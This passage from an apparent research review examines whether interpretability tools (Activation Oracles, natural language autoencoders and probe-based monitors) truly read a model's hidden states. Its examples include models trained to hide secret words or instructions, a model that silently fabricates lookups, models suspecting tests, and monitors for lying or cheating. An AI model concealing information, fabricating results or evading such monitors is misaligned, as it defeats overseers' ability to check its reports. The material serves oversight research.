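Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizers draw on their own knowledge. The second row supports this, since a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero there. But much of the accuracy in both rows may come from guessing. A verbalizer that has learned the ten possible sports can pick one at random and be right one time in ten, or more often by picking a common one. Patchscopes has a higher chance because it produces 32 outputs. If these name k different values out of ten equally common ones, one of them will be right in k/10 of cases, so naming three or four values is enough to reach about 0.35.

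Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. With the shuffled facts, Patchscopes scored 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on favourite board game. Li and colleagues also sampled an ordinary Llama just as many times without any activations, and it scored 0.19 on both, so the Patchscopes scores are only weak evidence of access to the target.

The probe's results don't establish how much of the facts could be read from the activations. The probe was trained on 160 people, about 16 per value, and each of the 40 test people changes its accuracy by 2.5 points. It had no prior knowledge, so its score came from the activations or from the frequencies of the values. Its average score of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that the activations held the facts in a readable form. The persona tests show clearly that verbalizers can give answers the target doesn't support, but they are less informative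 about whether a verbalizer can read knowledge that is present.

An answer can also come from the wording of the question. LIT answered that New Zealand's currency was the shekel when the prompt was worded to say it "must be", but when the prompt more tentatively suggested the forint, LIT corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make the strongest case that training can overcome these problems. An Activation Oracle is a verbalizer trained on a much broader mixture of tasks than LIT. For each activation v, the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds v to the placeholder's state h, scaled to the same length:

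h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training data consist of about a million examples:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts the words before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.
- In 336,000, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- In 64,000, it answers questions about the instructions that a developer has given the target, such as to talk like a pirate.

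All the activations used to train the oracle came from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracle to versions of that model that had been trained further and had learned secrets or facts the oracle had never seen. The oracle's own knowledge can't easily explain a correct answer about these.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 models has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The prompt is a demand for the word and contains no clue to it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In a second test, the target had learned to treat its user as male or female and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

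In a third test, the target receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier method. This result is harder to interpret than the others, because the encoded instruction is part of the input and an oracle that recovered the encoded text could in principle decode it itself. On one of the three tests, a method without access to activations did better than the oracle.

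Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled-persona test with 100 people. Averaged over three open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for the full oracle. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, though the broader training mixture made no clear difference for that model. A score of 14% is low, but it is hard to get from the names because shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes. Many attribute values in the paper's data belong to only three to five people, so guessing one of these values would usually score 3% to 5%.

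The targets' own knowledge was also fragile. They correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. In two model families, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target whose activations it read. This suggests the activations contained facts the target could not use in that format.

In another experiment, the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt, so whatever both models carried forward from the prompt largely canceled. Even when the prompt was an innocuous request for a joke, the oracle's descriptions helped an AI investigator identify that one model had learned to give risky financial advice. The descriptions were about as useful as an earlier method built for such differences.

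These results are good evidence that trained verbalizers can convey privileged information, but the verbalizers are also unreliable. On Taboo, about four in five answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often guesses and has not learned to express uncertainty.

### Text inversion in Activation Oracles

More than half of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so text inversion is close to what it has learned to do. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on tasks related to safety. In one sample, about half of the answers were too generic to be wrong, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were plainly invented. While the target worked on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that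 the target was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

Three of their tasks gave no advantage to an oracle that only recovered the text. In the first, the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It repeatedly answered "10" or "12", even when the true result was 138 or −8,369.

In the second, a hint about the user's opinion had changed the target's answer, but the target's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. The oracle scored at most 0.60 at recognising these cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe scored 0.77, but that is probably too high because it was measured on the probe's own training data.

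The third task used puzzles with and without a key piece of information. Jakkli and colleagues took a neutral phrase from the reasoning about a complete puzzle and inserted it into the reasoning about the incomplete one. The phrase's tokens were the same in both places, but their activations differed because the earlier text differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both on whether information was missing. It never identified what was missing. This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers depended on the phrase itself. However, nobody had checked whether the target model's activations at those tokens represented that information was missing, so even an ideal reader of those activations might have failed.

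The oracle's own weights caused a different problem in tests on politically censored topics. Qwen3's weights contain facts about events such as the Tiananmen Square killings, but the model often refuses to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the target was hiding something. Across three topics, it detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and seven of nine without them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen3 with the same facts in its weights, and its training seems to have made it less likely to refuse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version of the study, recommends also running every oracle test without activations as a standard check.

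The same study contains a clear success, in which Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations. At low strength, the target's text hardly changed, and a language model that read the text detected nothing, but the oracle described the target as thinking about "the mysteries of the sea". Neither the text nor the questions contained any such clue, so the information must have come from the activations. However, the experimenters had supplied it as a direction that affects every token, which may be easier to recognise than a fact or plan that the target computed itself.

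### AObench

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that training on LatentQA questions encourages guessing, because the answer often can't be read from the activations. To try to fix this, they have a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle sees activations only from the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from what the target was already representing there.

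They also built AObench, a suite of eleven tests that includes secret words, predicted numbers, missing information and two measures of vague or invented answers. On a scale where chance is zero, the original recipe scored 0.244. New questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vague answers were still common.

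One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Passing it shows that the oracle doesn't just read the tokens at that position. The oracle could still be inverting text, because attention carries traces of the earlier text into those activations. Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight, and each time it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

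Bauer and colleagues dispute some of the earlier negative results. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides useful differences in the probability they assign to "Yes". On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its ranking score was 0.83. This probably explains part of the disagreement. But Jakkli and colleagues had also reported ranking scores, so the difference may lie in the models, the data or how each group calculated the scores.

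The number of activations also matters. When the oracle had to explain why a target was about to revise its reasoning, its average grade was 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. More activations also make the text easier to recover, but text recovery alone doesn't explain the higher grade, because the oracle with 50 activations did better than a copy of the target that read the full text.

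Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same task but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence, and point out that the text-reading model is a copy of the target, so it can produce the same activations internally. If the result holds up, an oracle for an unmodified model could still show where in the network some information is available, but it would add little for someone who only wants to monitor the model. Comparison with a model that reads the text matters equally for other monitors.

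### Confidence and the choice of question

A verbalizer can answer fluently even when it has read nothing from the activations, so its answers need a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five such measures on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and measure. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When the investigator could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly worked best and also made the answers more accurate. For free-form answers, the best measure was agreement among twenty samples.

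Bauer and colleagues found agreement useful as well. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement measures how consistent the oracle's answers are, not where they came from, since an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem is also consistent.

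*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) shows how much an oracle's performance depends on the question it is given. It tested whether an oracle could detect from the same activations each time that a target model was about to recommend walking instead of driving.

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is the model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
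| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The paper concludes that a negative answer from an oracle means little unless the same wording has worked on a known case. This is sound advice, but the success in the last row is modest. An oracle can guess when a question names two options, and random guessing would get 11 or more out of 16 right about one time in ten. An oracle that preferred the word "walk" would do better than random guessing on these 16 cases.

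### Oracles that learn not to read a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles got worse when they trained on the activations of the model they would investigate. The researchers gave each copy of Qwen3-8B one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracles trained on the usual tasks, which did not ask for the secret word.

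For the copies that learned only to give hints about their word, exact recovery was as follows.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

The oracle fails on the specific secret of the model it was trained on. When a target had two secrets, leaf and moon, the oracle trained on the leaf model gave a high probability to moon but not to leaf, and the moon oracle did the opposite. The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on a late layer could identify the secret far more often than chance, even though the oracle's output ranked the word low. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the word became much more likely again.

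A plausible reason is that the secret was present in all the activations during training but had nothing to do with the right answers. Training would then have rewarded the oracle for ignoring it.

The 94% is an average over five situations and does not measure how well oracles read hidden knowledge in general. In one situation the target was giving a hint, so an oracle could recover the hint's text and guess the word from it. Recovery was still strong when the target wrote a fixed or uninformative text, which offers no such clue. All the oracles did worse on targets that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

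*Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar problem with behaviour: oracles that started from models with an unusual habit rarely identified that habit. Developers may have no earlier version of the model without the problem to start from, because some behaviours emerge gradually or during the first stage of training. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, therefore, the target may lack it or the oracle may have learned to leave it out.

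### Requirements for a valid test

To attribute an answer to the target, researchers need to test a fact that the target holds and that is absent from the input text, the verbalizer's knowledge and the question. The Taboo test comes close to meeting these conditions. The fantasy personas meet them, but they show that the fact must also be present in the activations that the verbalizer receives. Researchers have to establish this by another method, such as a probe with enough training data. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a failure came from the verbalizer or from activations that lacked the fact.

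The most direct design changes only what the target knows. Train one copy of a model on the statement that Mohammad Aziz plays cricket and another on the statement that he skis. Give both the same text, and put the same question to the same verbalizer, which has learned neither statement. If its answers follow the target over many such people, the activations must be the source, because everything else is equal. Let a and b stand for the two sets of facts, and let P(a | target b) be the share of answers that match set a when the target has learned set b. The effect of the target's knowledge is then

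E = ½[P(a | target a) − P(a | target b) + P(b | target b) − P(b | target a)]

Guessing, favourite answers and inferences from the name raise both terms of each difference equally, so they cancel. E is close to 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for a verbalizer that ignores what the target has learned. The original and shuffled personas of Li and colleagues already form such a pair. For LIT and country of origin, E = ½[0.72 − 0.94 + 0.03 − 0.03] = −0.11. The verbalizer's answers did not follow the target's knowledge at all, even though its accuracy on the original facts was 0.72.

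A clearly positive E would show that the target's training put the fact into its activations and that the verbalizer can read it there. It would not show that the target uses the fact, which requires an intervention. It may also overstate how well the verbalizer reads ordinary knowledge, because training on a narrow set of facts or habits can leave a strong trace in a model's activations even on unrelated texts. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models. No equally clean test exists yet for facts and plans that a model acquires in normal training, because there is no second copy of the model that differs only in that respect.

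## Does rebuilding an activation from its description show that the description is true?

Researchers often don't know what a model's activations contain, so they can't check whether a verbalizer's description is right. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead provides a score that doesn't require this knowledge. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used them to investigate Anthropic's Claude models before release.

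### Training the two models

Both models start as copies of the target model. For an activation h from a middle or late layer, training works as follows:

1. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description z.
2. Give z to the reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear map plus a constant turns its state at the last token into a copy, ĥ.
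3. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce this error. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0.

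Plain copies of the target produced nonsense when given activations as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to what it had learned in the warm start.

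In early experiments without the warm start, some pairs of models gradually began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The descriptions are therefore readable because of the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction objective. Opus had seen only the text, so its lists were guesses about what a model might be processing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require descriptions to be faithful. They found many invented details in the descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one,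 but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and checking these by other methods.

### How a false word can work as a label

Suppose a story is set either in a forest or at a market, and a model's state is (1, 0) for the forest and (0, 1) for the market. A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could learn the following convention.

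| State | Real place | Description | Rebuilt state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Forest | "market" | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Market | "forest" | (0, 1) | 0 |

Every description is false, yet the FVE is 1, the same as for a pair whose descriptions are true. The reconstructor has learned to map "market" to the forest state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that consistently relabelling all descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes the relabelling.

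We can detect the convention with an independent reconstructor that learned from true descriptions. It turns "market" into (0, 1), an error of 2. Always returning the average state, (0.5, 0.5), gives an error of 0.5, so the FVE falls to 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such private codes in small transformers trained on stories that follow a template. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto reads the activation. An activity and a final discovery come later, so the activation can't contain them. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description of that story's activation scored 0.94 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect copy. Dingeto then changed one word of the description at a time.

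| Detail | Description | Story | Drop in score after changing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle (not yet read) | 0.14 |
| Discovery | shell | bead (not yet read) | 0.00 |

The score depended most on "paint", although the model had not yet read what Mia would do. Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the words in the coded positions affected the score. With an independent one, only 8% to 23% did. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not just due to the independent reconstructor being less accurate.

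Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so their NLAs probably don't rely on exact wording. But a code can also use false meanings, which survive a paraphrase. If "market" labels the forest state, "bazaar" could label it just as well.

It isn't clear how common private codes are in large models. Denamganaï tried an outside reconstructor on the descriptions from two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original one. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests.

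### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method, using activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev tested it by describing 1,000 activations and rebuilding each one from its description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the others. Yet for a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

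These results are compatible because picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The topic, the sentence structure and the position within the sentence can supply them even if every name is wrong.

Chalnev also asked GPT-5 to answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and trained linear probes to answer the same questions from the activations. These are the accuracies at the last token, in per cent.

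| Property | Linear probe | GPT-5 with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The last gap is partly due to training on English text alone, since adding other languages raised the score to 78.5%. The probes also had an advantage, because each was trained on the question it had to answer. The comparison still shows that the descriptions left out information that was easy to read from the activations.

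In multiplication problems with two-digit answers, such as 4 × 7, none of 50 descriptions gave the right answer, while a linear probe always found the first digit of the answer. Chalnev concludes that the activation contained this information. But there are few products of one-digit numbers, so the probe may have learned the digit from traces of the two factors.

A description can also score well by repeating the recent text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The Claude NLAs were used on different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is less impressive against this baseline.

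Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader reject false accounts that are close to the truth. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. Scores are scaled so that a reader with shuffled evidence gets 0% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. Methods that used Qwen's descriptions or its NLA's reconstructor scored 58% to 74% at picking out the right conversation. But a language model that used the descriptions to separate true accounts from close false ones scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%.

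### Auditing single claims

Dingeto's audit of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B used ordinary web text. A language model changed one specific claim in a description to a false alternative, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation again. If r is the score, the claim's effect is

r(original description) − r(description with the claim changed)

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% had an effect above 0.05, and 4.2% had one above 0.02.

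This doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false, because a true detail may change the activation too little to register, or the description may repeat it elsewhere. In a related control, the method also detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But a high score is no evidence for a claim if changing that claim leaves the score almost unchanged.

The general meaning of the descriptions mattered much more. Paraphrasing them lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, and masking all their content words lowered it to 0.04. Dingeto also trained linear probes to read specific facts and general topics from single activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered about 6% of the specifics and 18% of the topics. Many specifics may therefore be missing from the activation, in which case a verbalizer that names them is guessing.

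The edits need checking. One language model that Dingeto used to edit claims often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of claims with an effect look about seven times larger.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small linear classifiers must predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts readable. In the story models, the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, 44% to 46% of the words that a new verbalizer stated were true, compared with about 6% without RECAP. A separate probe also distinguished the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones much more reliably. However, RECAP can't help with a model that is already finished, and most of the gain fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. RECAP also doesn't make the model use the facts.

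### Confabulation during training

Two studies found no clear reduction in confabulation with further training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open-weight models and found that confabulation increased.

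They had a language model split each description into individual claims and compare these with the source text. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of claims. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the model's processing, which this method can't check. In their own training runs, the FVE had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects. Both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The descriptions also became more useful, for example in telling whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice.

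Lek and colleagues identify one reason why the objective can fail to reward true information. Suppose all activations and copies have length 1, and μ is the average of the activations that fit a description. The lowest expected error is then

2 − 2‖μ‖

Now suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average of the four directions is zero, so the lowest expected error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is also zero. The lowest expected error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

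Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

x = a·h + b·noise

The reconstructor has to estimate the noise. If x lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" rules out "up" and improves the estimate. The verbalizer's reward depends on the reconstructor's error across many noise levels. In this example, "horizontal" increases the reward by about ln 2, or one bit, because it rules out two of the four equally likely options.

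The table compares the final NLAs. Classification accuracy measures how well a language model can answer questions about the source text from the description alone.

| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
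| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA mainly keeps unsupported claims from increasing during training, and most claims still lack support. Its reward doesn't compare the description with the text either, so a pair of models that consistently swapped "horizontal" and "vertical" would get the same reward as a pair that used the words correctly.

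### Sufficient is not the same as faithful

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a philosophical distinction between sufficient and faithful descriptions. Rebuilding an activation tests whether its description is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to pick out the activation. A description is faithful if it correctly states the role the activation plays in producing the output.

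Their example is a two-part description of a state. The first part identifies the state by the apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry". The second explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. If the first part already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, the score won't change when the second is deleted or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does affect the copy, it improves the score by bringing the copy closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

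The deletion experiment seems to count against this argument, because true claims mattered more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, not the model's processing. This reply is convincing for claims about processing, but truth and closeness often go together in claims about the text, so the score is still weak evidence that those claims are true.

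NLAs have nonetheless helped in investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model answered in it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. NLAs also helped an auditing agent find a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model. These successes are consistent with Šekrst and Geld's argument, because a tool can produce useful leads even if many of its claims are false, and other evidence confirmed these leads. The training examples confirmed the first, and the researchers already knew about the motive they had planted.

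In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the described content on the model itself. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, but the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

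The second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description did not simply insert the answer, yet steering the model with the resulting difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that the state could represent the instructions and not a belief about rewards. The original behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

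Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to check. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions of more than 5% of transcripts suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. On seven of these, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate of these descriptions, but Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen with a state that tracks artificial formatting. The suspicion could also come from the verbalizer's knowledge. Its descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, which the verbalizer, as a copy of Claude, might recognise from a trace of the question.

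### Tests modelled on audits

Bazzani and Mossing built tests for three things an auditor might want to learn from an NLA, using Qwen3-8B as the target.

The first is latent knowledge, which a model has but can't or won't report. In the test, Qwen had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Across 32 ways of asking, it was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. This is a real gain, but training may have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at inferring such facts from traces of the text. Training a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions from the text alone would help show whether the gain comes from Qwen's latent knowledge or from the verbalizer's training.

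The second test measures whether a language model can tell from the description if a misleading hint caused Qwen's wrong answer. Qwen received 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. The hint had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. This test shows that researchers can sometimes check a causal claim by rerunning the model with the supposed cause removed, even if they have no access to the model's beliefs.

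The third test covers silent fabrication. Qwen had to look up a fact, citation or status that it could not obtain, and the test kept the cases where Qwen reliably invented one without admitting it. Some descriptions of these moments contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts were wrongly flagged as showing fabrication. But the activation may also contain traces of the failed lookup, and the verbalizer could infer the fabrication from those. The results also varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

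Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a learned summary of earlier positions. In a short final training phase, they used a language model as a judge to reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. Together, these changes improved most scores, including the accuracy of claims about the text. Applying the accuracy reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge also couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so the reward didn't cover them and gives no direct reason to trust them more.

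For long transcripts, activations were averaged over many tokens. This hid secret words that were readable mainly at one token, but it made fabrication easier to detect as long as the averaging window was no longer than the fabricated passage.

All scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a maths answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Information that helps an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so training can replace it with details that contribute more.

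Neither longer training nor the changes to the method improved detection of the hints' influence. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. In a similar test on two other models, however, Denamganaï found the hint's influence in the activations with a linear probe, but the hint never appeared in the NLAs' descriptions.

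### Separating true claims from useful labels

Researchers can combine three checks: changing a single claim in the description, repeating that change with an independent reconstructor, and intervening on the described content in the target model. The table shows the expected results in clear cases.

| Kind of claim | Changing it affects the partner's copy | Changing it affects an independent copy | Intervening changes behaviour as the claim predicts |
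|---|---|---|---|
| True account of something the model uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True account of something the model doesn't use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private label | Yes | No | No |
| False account in words related to the state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented addition that the reconstructor ignores | No | No | No |

An independent reconstructor can be used to detect private labels, but not a false description whose words are related to the text the model is processing. In the earlier example of a model that summarises a fraud trial, a description might wrongly attribute deceptive intent to the model. Any reconstructor that associates deception with texts about fraud may still rebuild the activation well from that description. Testing whether the activation makes the model itself more deceptive requires an intervention.

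Šekrst and Geld propose first editing a claim in the description. If the edit doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The comparison should include random changes of the same size, and the predicted behaviour should not simply repeat the edited words, as it did with "mouse".

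A failed intervention doesn't prove the description false. In Opus 4.6, replacing the whole state with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description did not change the rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently changed the rhyme at a layer where earlier research had located the plan for it.

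## Does a monitor read the model's state or judge the case itself?

Unlike a verbalizer, which describes what it has supposedly found, a monitor usually returns only a score. The score doesn't show whether the verdict came from the model's state or from the monitor's own judgment of the case.

Researchers train an activation monitor, which is a probe, to recognise the model states that accompany behaviours such as lying or cheating. The probe can also succeed by recognising the topic, the format of the prompt or an instruction in it. A language-model monitor reads what the target model wrote or did and also uses its own knowledge to judge the case. If no honest program can pass the tests in a coding task, the monitor may predict that the target cheated before processing any of the target's code.

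Activation monitors and language-model monitors need different checks. Researchers can compare an activation monitor with a classifier that sees only the text. For a language-model monitor, they can withhold parts of the transcript and measure how much worse its verdicts become.

### Three kinds of reasoning or three benchmarks

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the hypothesis that best explains some observations). Using 250 questions of each kind, they found that a linear probe on layer 32 of 40 distinguished the three with 100% accuracy.

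However, each kind came from its own benchmark, so the probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four. A classifier that sees only this number could get two thirds of the questions right, by identifying every abductive question and guessing between the other two kinds. (The paper reports only 33.3% for such a classifier.)

Text properties that correlate with the label in this way are called surface confounds. To remove them, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the model's state from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction from the state and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

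The paper concludes that format explains the entire separation, but the test could hardly have come out differently. Each kind of reasoning comes from its own source, so subtracting what the source predicts also removes the average difference between the three kinds. When all three groups have the same average state, a logistic-regression probe minimises its training loss by ignoring the activations, so it would fall to chance even if the model did reason in three different ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may remove real signal. The study does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes. Testing whether they exist would require different kinds of reasoning in the same format, ideally from the same benchmark.

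They also added the difference between two groups' average states while the model answered up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. The model then got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so p = 6/21, or 0.286. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

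### Matched sets and blind classifiers

Braun's study of benchmark contamination deals with surface confounds before any probing starts. The suspect questions and a reference set that the model did not see must be so similar that someone reading only the questions could do no better than chance at guessing which set each one came from. Sets from before and after a model's training cutoff fail this requirement because their topics and vocabulary differ, and classifiers that never query the model can separate them well.

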